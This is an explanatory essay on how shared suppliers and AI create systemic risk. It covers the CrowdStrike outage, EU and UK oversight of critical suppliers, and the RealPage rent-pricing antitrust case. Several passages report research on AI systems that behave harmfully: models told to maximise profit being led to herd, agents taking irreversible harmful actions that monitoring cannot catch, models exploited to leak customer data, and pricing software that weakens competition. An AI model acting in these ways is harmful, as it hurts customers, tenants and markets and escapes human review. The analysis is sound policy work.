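On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file describing new kinds of attack for its software to detect on Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion, including about $1.15 billion at banks.

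The computers crashed because CrowdStrike's new detection rules could refer to 21 items of data, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had never used the 21st item, so neither testing nor normal use revealed the mistake. The July 19 file did use it, and the software tried to read data that wasn't there. The software ran in the core of Windows, so the error stopped the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then the affected computers were crashing each time they restarted, and people had to repair most of them by hand.

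### A sound assessment of the vendor

A bank assessing CrowdStrike's software a year before the outage might have estimated that it would cut the yearly chance of a $50 million ransomware attack from 3% to 1%, an expected saving of $1 million a year. It might also have estimated a 2% yearly chance of a bad update costing $5 million, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. On those estimates, the bank should have bought the software, and the outage would not show that the decision was wrong.

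The assessment left out the chance that the bank's payment processor, its main competitors and the local hospital would all lose their computers on the same morning. Like the medical clinics in the earlier example, the bank did not know who else ran the same software. No financial authority in the EU or the UK yet directly oversaw suppliers of such software, so nobody had assessed the risk of a joint failure.

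Careful customers could do little to protect themselves from the outage. CrowdStrike let them run an older version of its main program, so that other customers would discover any faults first. But this setting did not apply to the files describing new attacks, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages. It could have prevented the outage on its own by doing this earlier, so the outage was not purely structural by the test that Shah and colleagues use.

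The fault was in ordinary code, not an AI model, and people noticed it within minutes. An AI supplier's failure can be harder to notice. If many banks use the same model to assess borrowers and an update makes it slightly underestimate the risk of lending to small restaurants, the model will keep running, and the banks may not discover the error until the restaurants stop repaying their loans.

### Eleven features of AI and five sources of risk

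The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. In a report for its scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, set out to work through the ways AI could make such risks worse. They began with five sources of systemic risk that economists already knew:

- Liquidity mismatch: banks owe money on demand but lend it for years, so a loss of confidence can start a run.
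- Common exposure: many firms are vulnerable to the same shock.
- Interconnectedness: losses at one firm spread to others through loans and contracts.
- Lack of substitutes: a critical service has very few suppliers. The report's example is the CrowdStrike outage, which it misdates to 2025.
- Leverage: heavy borrowing leads to fire sales like the one described earlier.

They then listed eleven existing features of AI, such as speed, opacity and a tendency to invent facts, and two that may appear later, self-awareness and complete human reliance on AI. For each feature, they asked which of the five sources it could create or amplify. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems affects all five. Supplier concentration, model uniformity and the two possible future features each affect four. Uncertainty about AI's legal status affects only one, the lack of substitutes, because a court ruling could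 disable a product that has few alternatives.

If only a few companies supply AI to banks, many banks will depend on each one. Building a rival model is very expensive, so a bank whose supplier gets into trouble has few alternatives. Suppliers may also care less about financial stability than a regulator would, and this may affect the advice their products give.

The checklist is useful, but its counts don't measure danger. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge that a feature affecting two sources of risk could be worse than one affecting four. The counts also depend on how they divided the features. They list AI's inscrutability and the difficulty of monitoring it separately, linking the first to one source of risk and the second to all five, although AI is hard to monitor largely because it is hard to understand.

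### Existing tools, and what they leave out

Cecchetti and colleagues then argue, with some qualifications, that regulators' existing tools are enough to deal with these risks. They would recalibrate capital and liquidity requirements, since AI may help depositors withdraw money faster and cyberattacks may become more common. They would also use more circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far. Their other suggestions are to label financial products that use AI, require firms to understand the AI they use, and make AI suppliers bear some of the losses their products cause.

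They qualify their "yes" by saying that supplier concentration, model uniformity and more frequent cyberattacks may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". Concentration and uniformity were near the top of their list. The "yes" therefore applies best to dangers that AI speeds up, such as bank runs and fire sales, and least to those that come from sharing a supplier.

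Capital requirements don't help much when a shared supplier fails. If the system that processes a bank's payments stops, more capital helps the bank survive the loss of business, but its customers still can't pay their rent until the system is running again.

Regulating the suppliers would be more direct, but the EU's macroprudential authorities have no power to do so. AI suppliers are not financial institutions, and most are based outside the EU. Someone else would therefore have to make suppliers share in losses, as the report proposes. Cecchetti and colleagues say the law would first have to settle who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

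### Warnings from central banks in 2026

Central banks became more worried during 2026, though their evidence about shared suppliers remains thin. In March, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees risks to the whole UK financial system, concluded that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly. It asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

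By July, the committee thought that advances in AI had significantly increased the risks from cyberattacks, because more capable systems can find and exploit weaknesses on a larger scale (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). In November, it warned that AI agents in different institutions could react to similar information and so amplify price swings and cash shortages (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

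Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, warned G20 finance ministers in a letter dated August 28 that the most capable AI models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). Bailey wanted financial firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. He also called on governments to support the safe release of AI models as a priority. The FSB has no authority over AI developers. It said only that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate (FSB, 2026).

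*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, by Weistroffer (2026) at the European Central Bank (ECB), covers banks, asset managers and the companies they finance. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), one of its findings is that institutions can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks. If one bank used a model to detect fraud and another used the same model to answer customers, an outage would interrupt both.

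The ECB research also describes how a bank that uses no AI can still lose money if AI ruins the companies it lends to. The Bank of England noted in March that investors in private credit (loans made by funds instead of banks) were already worried about loans to software companies. If many lenders have made similar loans, they share an exposure to AI even if they don't share a supplier, and overseeing suppliers would not remove it.

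Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, though mostly with limited autonomy, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). In the UK, a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

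Concentration depends on how many banks rely on the same supplier, which neither figure measures. If ten banks each bought all their AI from a different supplier, the share of outside AI would be 100%, but no two banks would share a supplier. If they all bought half their AI from the same company, the share would be only 50%, but one failure could affect all ten. Authorities need to know which suppliers each bank uses and for what.

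There is some direct evidence of concentration among suppliers. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium, a group of financial and technology firms that advises the Bank, surveyed their professional contacts and found few alternative suppliers of models or computing power (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). A survey of one's own contacts is a weak basis for policy, but the result is plausible because the cost of training a leading model keeps most companies out of the market.

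### Do similar models herd?

Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned in the ECB article *The rise of artificial intelligence* that widespread use of AI might increase herding. In the strict sense, traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy other people. The term is also used more loosely for many traders doing the same thing at the same time, perhaps because they all read the same news in the same way.

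Two economists at the US Federal Reserve, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested the strict kind in 2025. They had language models take part in a version of a well-known laboratory experiment that other economists had run with financial professionals. Participants take turns trading one asset. Each sees the price and the earlier trades, and receives a private clue about the asset's value.

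A simple example shows when copying makes sense. Suppose a share is worth either $0 or $100, with equal probability, and each trader gets a clue that is right 70% of the time. The first trader's clue points to $100, so she values the share at $70 and buys at the starting price of $50. If the dealer who sets the price infers her clue from the purchase, he raises the price to $70. Suppose the second trader's clue points to $0. It cancels out the first trader's clue, so he values the share at $50 and should sell. As long as the price reflects what earlier trades reveal, traders do best by following their own clues.

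Now suppose the first two traders have both bought after good clues, but the dealer doubts that they know anything and raises the price only to $60. A third trader with a bad clue has two good clues and one bad clue to consider, which makes the share worth $70. Buying at $60 is therefore the profitable choice, even though the trader's own clue is bad. If later traders reason the same way, their clues stop influencing the price, and the price can stay wrong for a long time.

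Hansen and Lee found that the language models relied mainly on their private clues and made rational choices more often than the human professionals had, though the models also showed some human biases. This suggests that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But when Hansen and Lee told the models to maximize profit, the models could be led to herd when herding was profitable. The result therefore depends partly on the instructions, and trading firms will almost certainly tell their software to make a profit.

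The experiment is good evidence against the idea that language models naturally copy one another. It is less relevant to looser herding, where models act alike without copying, which is closer to what the Bank of England described in November. Each participant in the experiment received a separate clue, but in a real market, a hundred copies of one model may misinterpret the same sentence in a company report without responding to one another.

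How much this matters depends on the correlation between the traders' errors. If N traders each make errors of the same typical size σ, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, then the variance (the square of the typical size) of their average error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / N].

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change. The table shows the typical error of the average opinion of 100 traders, as a share of one trader's typical error:

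| Correlation between errors | Error of the average of 100 traders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.77 | 88% |

The errors of the language models that Spiro tested have a correlation of 0.77 with one another, compared with about 0.2 for human forecasters. Combining many human forecasts cancels out about half of the typical error, but combining the models' forecasts cancels out hardly any, so asking 100 models would be little better than asking one.

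Spiro's models forecast events but did not trade, and real firms can respond differently to the same forecast. A pension fund that wants a steady income may do the opposite of a hedge fund that wants a quick profit. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out, which may reduce some of the agreement. They also mention that the few investment funds that advertise their use of AI have done no better or worse than similar funds.

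Uniformity in finance also predates AI. Traders learn the same theories from the same textbooks, and the four largest suppliers of financial risk management software already have more than half the market. The concern that similar models will make similar mistakes is reasonable and has some support from forecasting, but nobody has yet shown that AI has made trading in real markets more uniform.

### A mathematical model of many agents

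*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is a theoretical study of AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions instead of only making predictions. It adapts a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the loan that the bank would lose, times the amount lent. For an agent, the expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius". For example, if an agent has a 0.1% chance of sending wrong payments in a given month, and the error would cost $2,000 for each of 50 accounts, the expected harm is 0.001 × $2,000 × 50 = $100 a month.

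A bank can manage a risk of that size. Nagaraj and Lee then consider a large number of agents that share one underlying model. They use a measure called expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, say the worst 1% of months. The following figures are a simplified illustration. They assume that each agent, or the model they all share, fails in 1% of months:

| Number of agents | Share failing in the worst 1% of months, separate models | Same, one shared model |
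|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% | 100% |

When agents use separate models, adding more of them makes the group safer because an unusually large share becomes very unlikely to fail together. This benefit disappears when they all share one model. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result, in which a shared model sets a minimum expected shortfall that adding agents cannot lower.

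AI agents can pass faults to one another. If each faulty agent causes an average of 0.5 others to fail, one initial fault leads to an average of two failures, including the first. At an average of 0.9, it leads to ten. Above 1, the fault can spread through much of the system. Separating agents into groups can stop this kind of spread, but agents in separate groups can still fail together if they run on the same model.

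Deliberate attacks make sharing a model more dangerous. Suppose that finding a way to exploit a model costs $1 million and brings in $10,000 from each firm that uses it. The attack loses money if 50 firms use the model but makes a $4 million profit if 500 do. Each firm that adopts the model therefore makes the other users a slightly more attractive target. Nagaraj and Lee also find that firms whose agents can infect one another spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to other firms. This is the same kind of externality as in the earlier example of 100 firms and a profitable tool, and it gives regulators a reason to intervene.

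Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that monitoring cannot reduce the danger from irreversible actions, so only prevention works. This follows largely from their assumptions that a reviewer can't intercept an irreversible action and that monitoring doesn't affect how often such actions occur. The conclusion is correct for actions that can't be delayed. But a bank that holds large payments for an hour before releasing them has made those payments reversible for that hour, and a good monitor becomes useful again. The paper's figures are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting the model to real data as the main open problem.

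One recommendation is to limit shared dependence on any single model before problems occur. This would trade rare total failures for more frequent partial ones. If firms divided themselves equally among five models, each failing independently in 1% of months, a failure affecting at least a fifth of the firms would occur in about 4.9% of months, compared with 1% if they all used the same model, but all five models would almost never fail together. That is probably a good trade for a payment system, where customers of a failed bank can use another bank. It only works if the models fail independently, and Spiro's results suggest that models from different companies may not.

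### Direct oversight of suppliers

Regulators have so far chosen to supervise some suppliers directly, a more modest remedy than forcing firms to diversify. These suppliers are called critical third parties, and they are supervised because so many regulated firms depend on them. They are often outside the regulated sector.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and give it to its supervisor. Combining these registers is more useful than pooling ordinary risk registers because the DORA registers include the suppliers' names. An authority can use them to count how many banks depend on one cloud company, which no bank could do alone.

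The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use this information to decide which suppliers are critical. DORA gives them four criteria: how a large-scale failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its client firms are, how much those firms rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. These resemble the indicators for systemically important banks, but they measure dependence on a service instead of financial size.

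The UK's scheme began operating at about the same time. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators then set rules for the supplier on matters such as testing, reporting incidents and planning for recovery.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three European financial authorities | The Treasury |
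| Basis | Four criteria, using firms' registers | Threat to stability or confidence |
| Main powers over the supplier | Demand information, inspect, make recommendations | Set rules, demand information, give directions |
| Last resort | National authorities can make firms stop using the supplier | Regulators can restrict what the supplier provides to firms |
| Designations | 19 companies on the first list, November 2025 | None by April 2026 |

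The EU has limited power over these suppliers. A supplier that refuses to provide information or allow an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, the penalty could reach €1 million a day and about €180 million in total, or roughly 0.5% of yearly turnover. But the penalty does not apply to a supplier that cooperates and then rejects the recommendations. That supplier must explain why, and the authorities can publicize its refusal.

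National authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of a supplier, but this power would be hard to use. Moving a large bank from one cloud company to another can take years, and other banks would be trying to move at the same time. The suppliers know this, so the threat may not influence them much.

The UK has been slower to designate companies. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia interrupted services around the world, including those of several British banks. Six months later, Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the UK's powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, expected the first decisions before the end of 2026 but would not name the companies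 under consideration. In July, the Bank of England's committee was still stressing the need to implement the scheme.

### AI developers and the first EU list

The EU's first list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with companies such as IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom. It doesn't include any company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or the French developer Mistral. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM also build AI models, but they are on the list because banks depend on them for technology services in general.

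This leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, because many banks use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through one of the big cloud companies, whose services the authorities can inspect. The authorities could check whether the cloud company has a plan for a model going offline. They would learn less about how the developer tests a new version, or whether that version makes the same mistake at every bank.

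DORA covers digital and data services generally, so an AI developer could qualify as a critical supplier. The first of its four criteria for that status is the effect a supplier's failure would have on the whole sector. Cecchetti and colleagues read the law too narrowly when they say that it applies to critical suppliers only for their cloud computing and disregards the systemic risks those suppliers create. They are right, however, that its main purpose is to keep services running, and a model can lead 50 banks to make the same kind of loan without any operational failure.

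CrowdStrike isn't on the first list either. Leaving it out is reasonable, since other companies sell similar security software and a bank could switch within a year. But nobody could have switched on the morning of July 19, and for payments, being able to replace a supplier within an hour may matter more than being able to replace it within a year. The trade association UK Finance notes that the Bank of England also expects resilience from important suppliers that it has not designated as critical.

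UK Finance also mentions the precautionary shutdown of a shared service, a danger that is especially relevant to AI. Suppose a developer discovers that criminals can make its model reveal customers' data, and withdraws the model the same day. This may be the responsible decision, but every bank that relies on the model loses it at once. Bailey's letter asked for both safe release of AI models and resilient suppliers, and in this case these goals conflict unless the banks can manage without the model for a while. Supervisors can require each bank to have a fallback, but they would also need to check that the banks have not all chosen the same one.

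## Rent-setting software and the reach of competition law

Landlords who share a supplier of pricing software may profit when it works as intended, while their tenants pay more. By contrast, when a supplier shared by many banks breaks down, the banks lose money along with everyone else.

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents. Landlords use its programs for nearly one in four apartments in buildings with at least five units, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025.

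### From one landlord's records to another's rents

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords gave RealPage access to private records of applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. RealPage used these records to train models that predicted, for example, how likely a tenant was to renew. It also used them whenever either of its two main programs recommended a rent to a competing landlord.

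Suppose a landlord has ten empty apartments and knows only that a building across the street advertises similar ones for $1,800. The landlord might ask $1,750 to be safe. If the landlord knew that the other building was almost full and that tenants there were renewing at $1,850, there would be little reason to offer a discount. RealPage's software could use such information without showing it to the landlord.

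The Justice Department also objected to how the software handled price limits. The software used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each recommendation, and it could go above the ceiling but not below the floor. RealPage encouraged landlords to accept recommendations automatically, and a landlord who wanted to reject one had to give a business reason.

The department made three claims under the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. It alleged that landlords had agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage, that they had agreed to align their pricing by using its software, and that RealPage had unlawfully monopolized the market for such software. RealPage settled without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, so the court never decided whether the claims were true.

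### How much rents rose

Higher rents among RealPage's customers could result from coordination, or from good software responding to a boom sooner than a building manager does. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate the two explanations with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used sources such as old industry surveys and press releases to work out which management companies used pricing software.

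Part of the software's effect was clearly better pricing. During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings that used it charged lower rents than similar buildings that didn't, and filled more apartments. During the 2014–2016 recovery, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies.

Other results looked more like coordination. Landlords using a program charged higher rents and had lower occupancy in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program. Quicker reactions to demand should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, but a shared rise in costs could also raise rents and lower occupancy. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore modelled tenants' choices in ten cities and tested whether landlords' prices better matched those of firms maximizing their own profits or their joint profits. The joint-profit assumption fitted better among users of the same program, but not across users of the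 two competing programs. The test was inconclusive for the period after RealPage bought the competing program in 2017.

They estimated that coordination raised rent by an average of $25 a month per apartment in 2019. For 4.2 million apartments, that comes to $1.26 billion a year, though the paper gives a total of about $1.5 billion.

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated a much higher $70 a month for 2023, or 4% of rent and $3.8 billion in total. Its method starts from the elasticity of demand, the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising rents 1%. The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) gives an elasticity of 4.79 for a typical building acting alone and 1.93 if all buildings raise rents together, because tenants then have fewer places to go. The council assumed that the elasticity for a group of coordinating landlords falls between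 these values in proportion to the group's share of the market.

In a simplified version, the most profitable rent for a landlord with elasticity e is

rent = cost × e / (e − 1).

If an apartment costs a landlord $1,300 a month to provide, a landlord pricing the building independently would charge $1,643 (1,300 × 4.79 / 3.79). If landlords with 20% of the market coordinate, their demand elasticity is 4.79 − 0.2 × (4.79 − 1.93) = 4.22, and they would charge $1,704, which is $61 more.

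The council assumed that landlords coordinated, citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's research, and took its elasticities from the same work, so its estimate doesn't independently confirm coordination. The council called its total a lower bound because other landlords may also raise their rents when RealPage's customers do. Even so, the $25 estimate seems more reliable because it uses data on individual buildings.

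RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of private data had lowered rents and vacancies, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. The results for the recession give this some support. A reply on the business site PYMNTS argues that landlords have little to gain from coordination because apartment buildings are usually almost full. A building with 100 apartments and 96 tenants can take in only four households from a more expensive rival. This could explain why the estimated effect is small, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero.

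Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026) that sharing information can also change rents without any collusion. Two landlords who learn that demand is strong may both charge more because each has a better forecast. Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that they could not examine the algorithms and do not know how coordination would have come about. There is fairly good evidence that rents were higher than under independent pricing, but it does not show what the landlords intended.

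### The landlord's side of the register

A landlord with 200 apartments collects an extra $60,000 a year if each rent rises by $25 a month. ISO's definition of risk covers good effects as well as bad ones, so a landlord whose objective is to earn money from its buildings would record the increase as an opportunity.

A conscientious landlord would also consider the effects on its tenants, as ISO's AI standards and NIST's framework recommend. But when the software suggests a higher rent, the landlord can't tell whether demand has risen or its competitors have received the same advice.

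In the earlier example of 100 firms and a profitable tool, the firms harmed themselves by failing to cooperate. Landlords face a social dilemma too. Each can fill empty apartments by undercutting the others, but all would earn more if none did. But tenants benefit when landlords fail to cooperate, so software that helps landlords keep rents up solves the landlords' dilemma at the tenants' expense.

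The register should also have a row for lawsuits, a risk that exists only because of competition law. In the United States, people harmed by a violation can sue for three times their losses. Leaving aside legal costs, a landlord that gains $60,000 and might have to pay $180,000 in damages still expects to profit if the chance of paying is below one in three.

### What the settlement changed

The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement on November 24, 2025. Its main terms apply to the software itself:

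| Part of the system | What the department objected to | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Use of competitors' current private data | Only the owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Use of sensitive private data | Data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Local detail | Models fitted to local markets | Nothing narrower than a state for current models, or the whole country for new ones |
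| Price limits | Firm floor, flexible ceiling | Equal flexibility both ways, set by each landlord |
| Accepting recommendations | Pressure on landlords to accept | No incentives to accept; each landlord chooses its own automatic settings |
| Surveys and meetings | Private data and pricing strategies passing between competitors | No new surveys for pricing; no discussion of pricing strategies at RealPage's meetings |

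A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months, and the government can inspect the company's code. The settlement lasts seven years but can end after four. It includes no damages, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

The Justice Department received eight public comments on its settlement with RealPage and stood by its terms (*Response to Public Comments*, 2026). A federal judge in North Carolina then approved the settlement (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, May 19, 2026).

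Other cases continue. North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's own case was still active. A group of states has asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that its federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date there, as Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reported.

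### What competition law adds to a management standard

Competition authorities can examine many firms together. The Justice Department could look at RealPage's agreements with competing landlords and assess their effect on the whole market. No landlord could have done this from its own records, and a landlord that tried to collect data on its competitors' rents might itself have broken the law.

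A competition authority can also set requirements for the vendor that the companies share. The medical clinics in the earlier example could change only their own use of a shared model, but one settlement with RealPage changes the software for all its customers.

Customers could still move to a vendor with fewer restrictions, so the Justice Department has also pursued the landlords. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, agreed in July 2026 to a proposed settlement that covers any pricing software it uses. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the company may not use other landlords' private data to set rents, or pool data from the different owners whose buildings it manages. It also may not agree with a competing manager to use the same pricing software.

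Private lawsuits help with what Smuha calls the threshold problem. A tenant who overpays by $25 a month loses $300 a year, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer, but a class action combines the claims of many tenants. Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of nearly $360 million.

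The settlements cover leases from October 2018 to November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official claims website. If rents were $25 a month too high for 4.2 million apartments throughout that period, tenants overpaid by about $9 billion, and the fund would return roughly 4% of that before legal fees. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the tenants might have won nothing at trial. Still, a landlord that had expected to pay back three times its gains would have greatly overestimated the amount.

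The class settlements also limit what governments can recover. In July 2026, a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders but not compensation for residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

### Agreement is hard to prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If competitors agree directly on a price, US courts usually apply the "per se rule" and hold the agreement illegal without asking whether it did any harm. For less clear-cut arrangements, they apply the "rule of reason". The plaintiff then has to show that the arrangement harmed competition, and the defendant can point to its benefits.

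The Tennessee court applied the rule of reason to RealPage. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the features that distinguished the case from ordinary price-fixing: landlords had started using the software at different times, had not communicated directly and had not left every decision to the algorithm. In December 2024, a federal judge in Seattle instead applied the per se rule in a similar case against Yardi, another supplier of rental software.

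McQuade (2025), in the *Iowa Law Review*, argues that current law doesn't deal adequately with schemes like RealPage's and that new legislation should target their most harmful features. In October 2025, New York passed a law against rent-setting algorithms that coordinate landlords' prices. RealPage challenged it in court the next month, arguing that it restricts free speech.

Restricting private data may not be enough either. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favours strong enforcement, warned that RealPage could still give competing landlords the same pricing rules. In its example, RealPage uses no private data but recommends an arbitrary 20% increase to all its customers in a city. Each landlord expects the others to receive similar advice, so each can safely raise rents by 10%. The institute asked the department to keep watching rents in the affected cities and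 reopen the case if rents stayed too high.

The settlement makes this harder by letting landlords set their own limits and reject recommendations freely. But many landlords can still rely on the same model. If it overestimates demand across a city, they may all charge too much, much as employers that share a hiring algorithm may all overlook the same good candidate.

### Two petrol stations and no agreement

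Prices can also rise when each firm watches only public information. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as much faster responses to competitors. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, they used adoption by a brand's headquarters to help isolate the effect of adoption at its stations.

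Stations' margins rose after they adopted the software, but only where they had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the software had worked simply by predicting demand better, stations with no competitors should have gained as well. This suggests that the software weakened competition.

Quick reactions could explain how. Suppose two stations each sell 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €1,000. One cuts its margin to 8 cents and attracts enough customers to sell 15,000 litres a day. If the other station takes a day to respond, the first earns €1,200, a gain of €200. If software at the other station matches the cut within five minutes, the gain is about 70 cents. Each station then earns €800 a day, so a station that expects a quick response has little reason to cut its price.

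German petrol stations have to report their price changes to a public database, so each can follow its competitors' prices without contacting them. Competition law generally lets firms respond independently to public prices, even if all of them end up charging more. A ban on such responses would be hard to write, because firms also compete by responding to each other's prices.

The study can't rule out the more ordinary explanation that a software company serving both stations may have coordinated their prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article based on the same research, discusses this possibility. An authority could investigate it by demanding the supplier's records. If the authority instead found two separate programs that had each learned not to start a price war, prices would still be higher, but there would probably be no agreement to prosecute.

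### Market power among AI suppliers

RealPage also dominated its own market. It and a rival with a similar market share had led the market for rent-setting software until RealPage bought the rival in 2017. After the purchase, more than 95% of the landlords using such software depended on RealPage, according to Calder-Wang and Kim. The Justice Department based its monopoly claim on RealPage's data as well as its size. It alleged that RealPage had built up a huge store of private data through its licences, so that other software companies could compete only by making similar agreements with landlords.

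The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966) that a company with monopoly power breaks the law only if it deliberately acquired or kept that power, as distinct from growing through a better product, business skill or luck. EU law likewise allows a company to be dominant but prohibits it from abusing that position. Companies compete to win customers, and punishing a company for succeeding would discourage the effort that benefits those customers.

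A company that supplies AI to half the banks in a country may therefore be acting lawfully, even if financial regulators worry about an outage. Competition authorities can try to prevent concentration by blocking mergers, but many important AI deals have been partnerships instead.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights such as shares of revenue and, in some cases, a degree of control or exclusivity. The AI developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's computing services, competing cloud companies can't bid for that business. The staff warned that the partnerships could make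 it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

The partnerships also help developers that could not otherwise afford to train large models, so they may increase competition among models while reducing it in cloud computing. In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ended its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI without judging this balance. It found that Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI but had not gained control, so the authority could not review the partnership as a merger.

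Authorities have more power when a dominant company shuts out competitors. In 2024, a US judge found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, largely by paying other companies to make its search engine the default. In September 2025, the judge banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google's AI app, Gemini, as well as for search. In December 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was unlawfully restricting other AI companies' access to WhatsApp.

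Such cases could give customers more suppliers to choose from, though the suppliers' models might still make similar mistakes. The cases would do little about harms caused by competition itself. For example, a company that replaces some of its staff with cheaper software and then cuts its prices is doing what competition law is meant to encourage.

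## Job loss that no single employer causes

A company that gets the same work done with fewer people has no failure to record in its risk register. Suppose a call centre replaces ten agents, who each cost $40,000 a year, with software that costs $100,000 a year. The call centre saves $300,000 a year, and its register might list threats to that saving, such as angry customers. The agents lose their wages, while the government pays unemployment benefits and collects less tax. TP, a large call-centre operator, hopes to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*.

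To estimate how much work its agents will lose, an employer would need to know what other employers will do. Say the area has 20 suitable job openings a month. If only this call centre cuts jobs, all ten agents find work within about two weeks, and together they lose about 2.5 months of work. If 30 employers each cut ten jobs at the same time, the last of the 300 agents waits 15 months and the average wait is 7.5 months. The total is then 2,250 months, or 900 times as much unemployment from 30 times as many job cuts.

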